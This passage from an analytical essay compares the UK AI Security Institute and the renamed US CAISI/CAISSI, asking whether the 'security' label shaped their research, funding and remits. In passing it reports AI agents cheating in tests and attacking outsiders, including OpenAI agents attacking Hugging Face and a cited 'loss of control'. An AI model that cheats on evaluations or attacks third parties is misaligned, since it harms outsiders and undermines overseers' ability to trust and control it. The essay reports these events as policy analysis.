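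Even the language of safety has survived, so if ministers meant to replace safety with security, they did not enforce the change very strictly. In 2026 the institute described its partnership with Microsoft as a way to strengthen "frontier AI safety", and it issued a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah to Narayan that September, also used the old term in its subject line.

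None of this rules out an effect from the name. A label could influence who applies for jobs or which funding bids ministers favour, and neither effect would leave much public evidence. The label might also have helped to bring in the managers with security backgrounds who later decided which researchers to hire. In that case, the name would have acted through staff and leadership, so they would not be an alternative explanation.

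### The American institute

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought CAISI was continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

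By November 2026 the American body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. Its stated remit does not mention alignment or loss of control, both of which the British institute lists.

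This is weak evidence that "security" served the British researchers better than "standards and innovation" served the Americans. The American centre was much smaller than the British institute before either changed its name, so it had less room for research that would not produce quick results. Its funding also did not change with its name. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

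Events have also pushed the two bodies in the same direction. Like the British institute, the American centre has published research on models that cheat in tests. At a hearing in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, cited a "loss of control at OpenAI" in arguing for a larger budget for the centre. The centre's remit didn't mention loss of control. He thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year, although his bill to establish the centre in law provided for $20 million.

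Comparing the British and American bodies can't isolate the effect of a name, because they differ in size, in their place in government and in how their governments want them to treat the industry. Each also got a new remit along with its new name, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. The cases may not be independent either, since Britain may have chosen "security" with Trump's government in mind. A fair test would compare two similar institutes, one that changed only its name and one that changed nothing.

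### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

Some of the most striking facts don't help us choose between the explanations. Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ to lead the institute in 2025 could have reassured the intelligence agencies that research on loss of control was serious, or it could equally have shifted the institute's attention towards the threats GCHQ already deals with. He may also simply have been a good candidate, since few people in government had run AI work on that scale.

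The same goes for the extra £120 million. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission and praised the institute's technical expertise and international influence. An industry that wants customers to trust AI might lobby for such a body under any name. But techUK also linked the funding to Britain's standing in debates about security and resilience, where the label presumably helps.

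The misalignment found in hacking tests fits all three explanations. The security remit gave the institute a reason to run the realistic cyber exercises that revealed it. Critics could reply that the discovery was accidental, and that a body less focused on hacking might have designed better tests for misalignment earlier. The agents would have cheated and attacked outsiders whatever the institute was called, but people would not have known unless somebody ran the tests and read the records.
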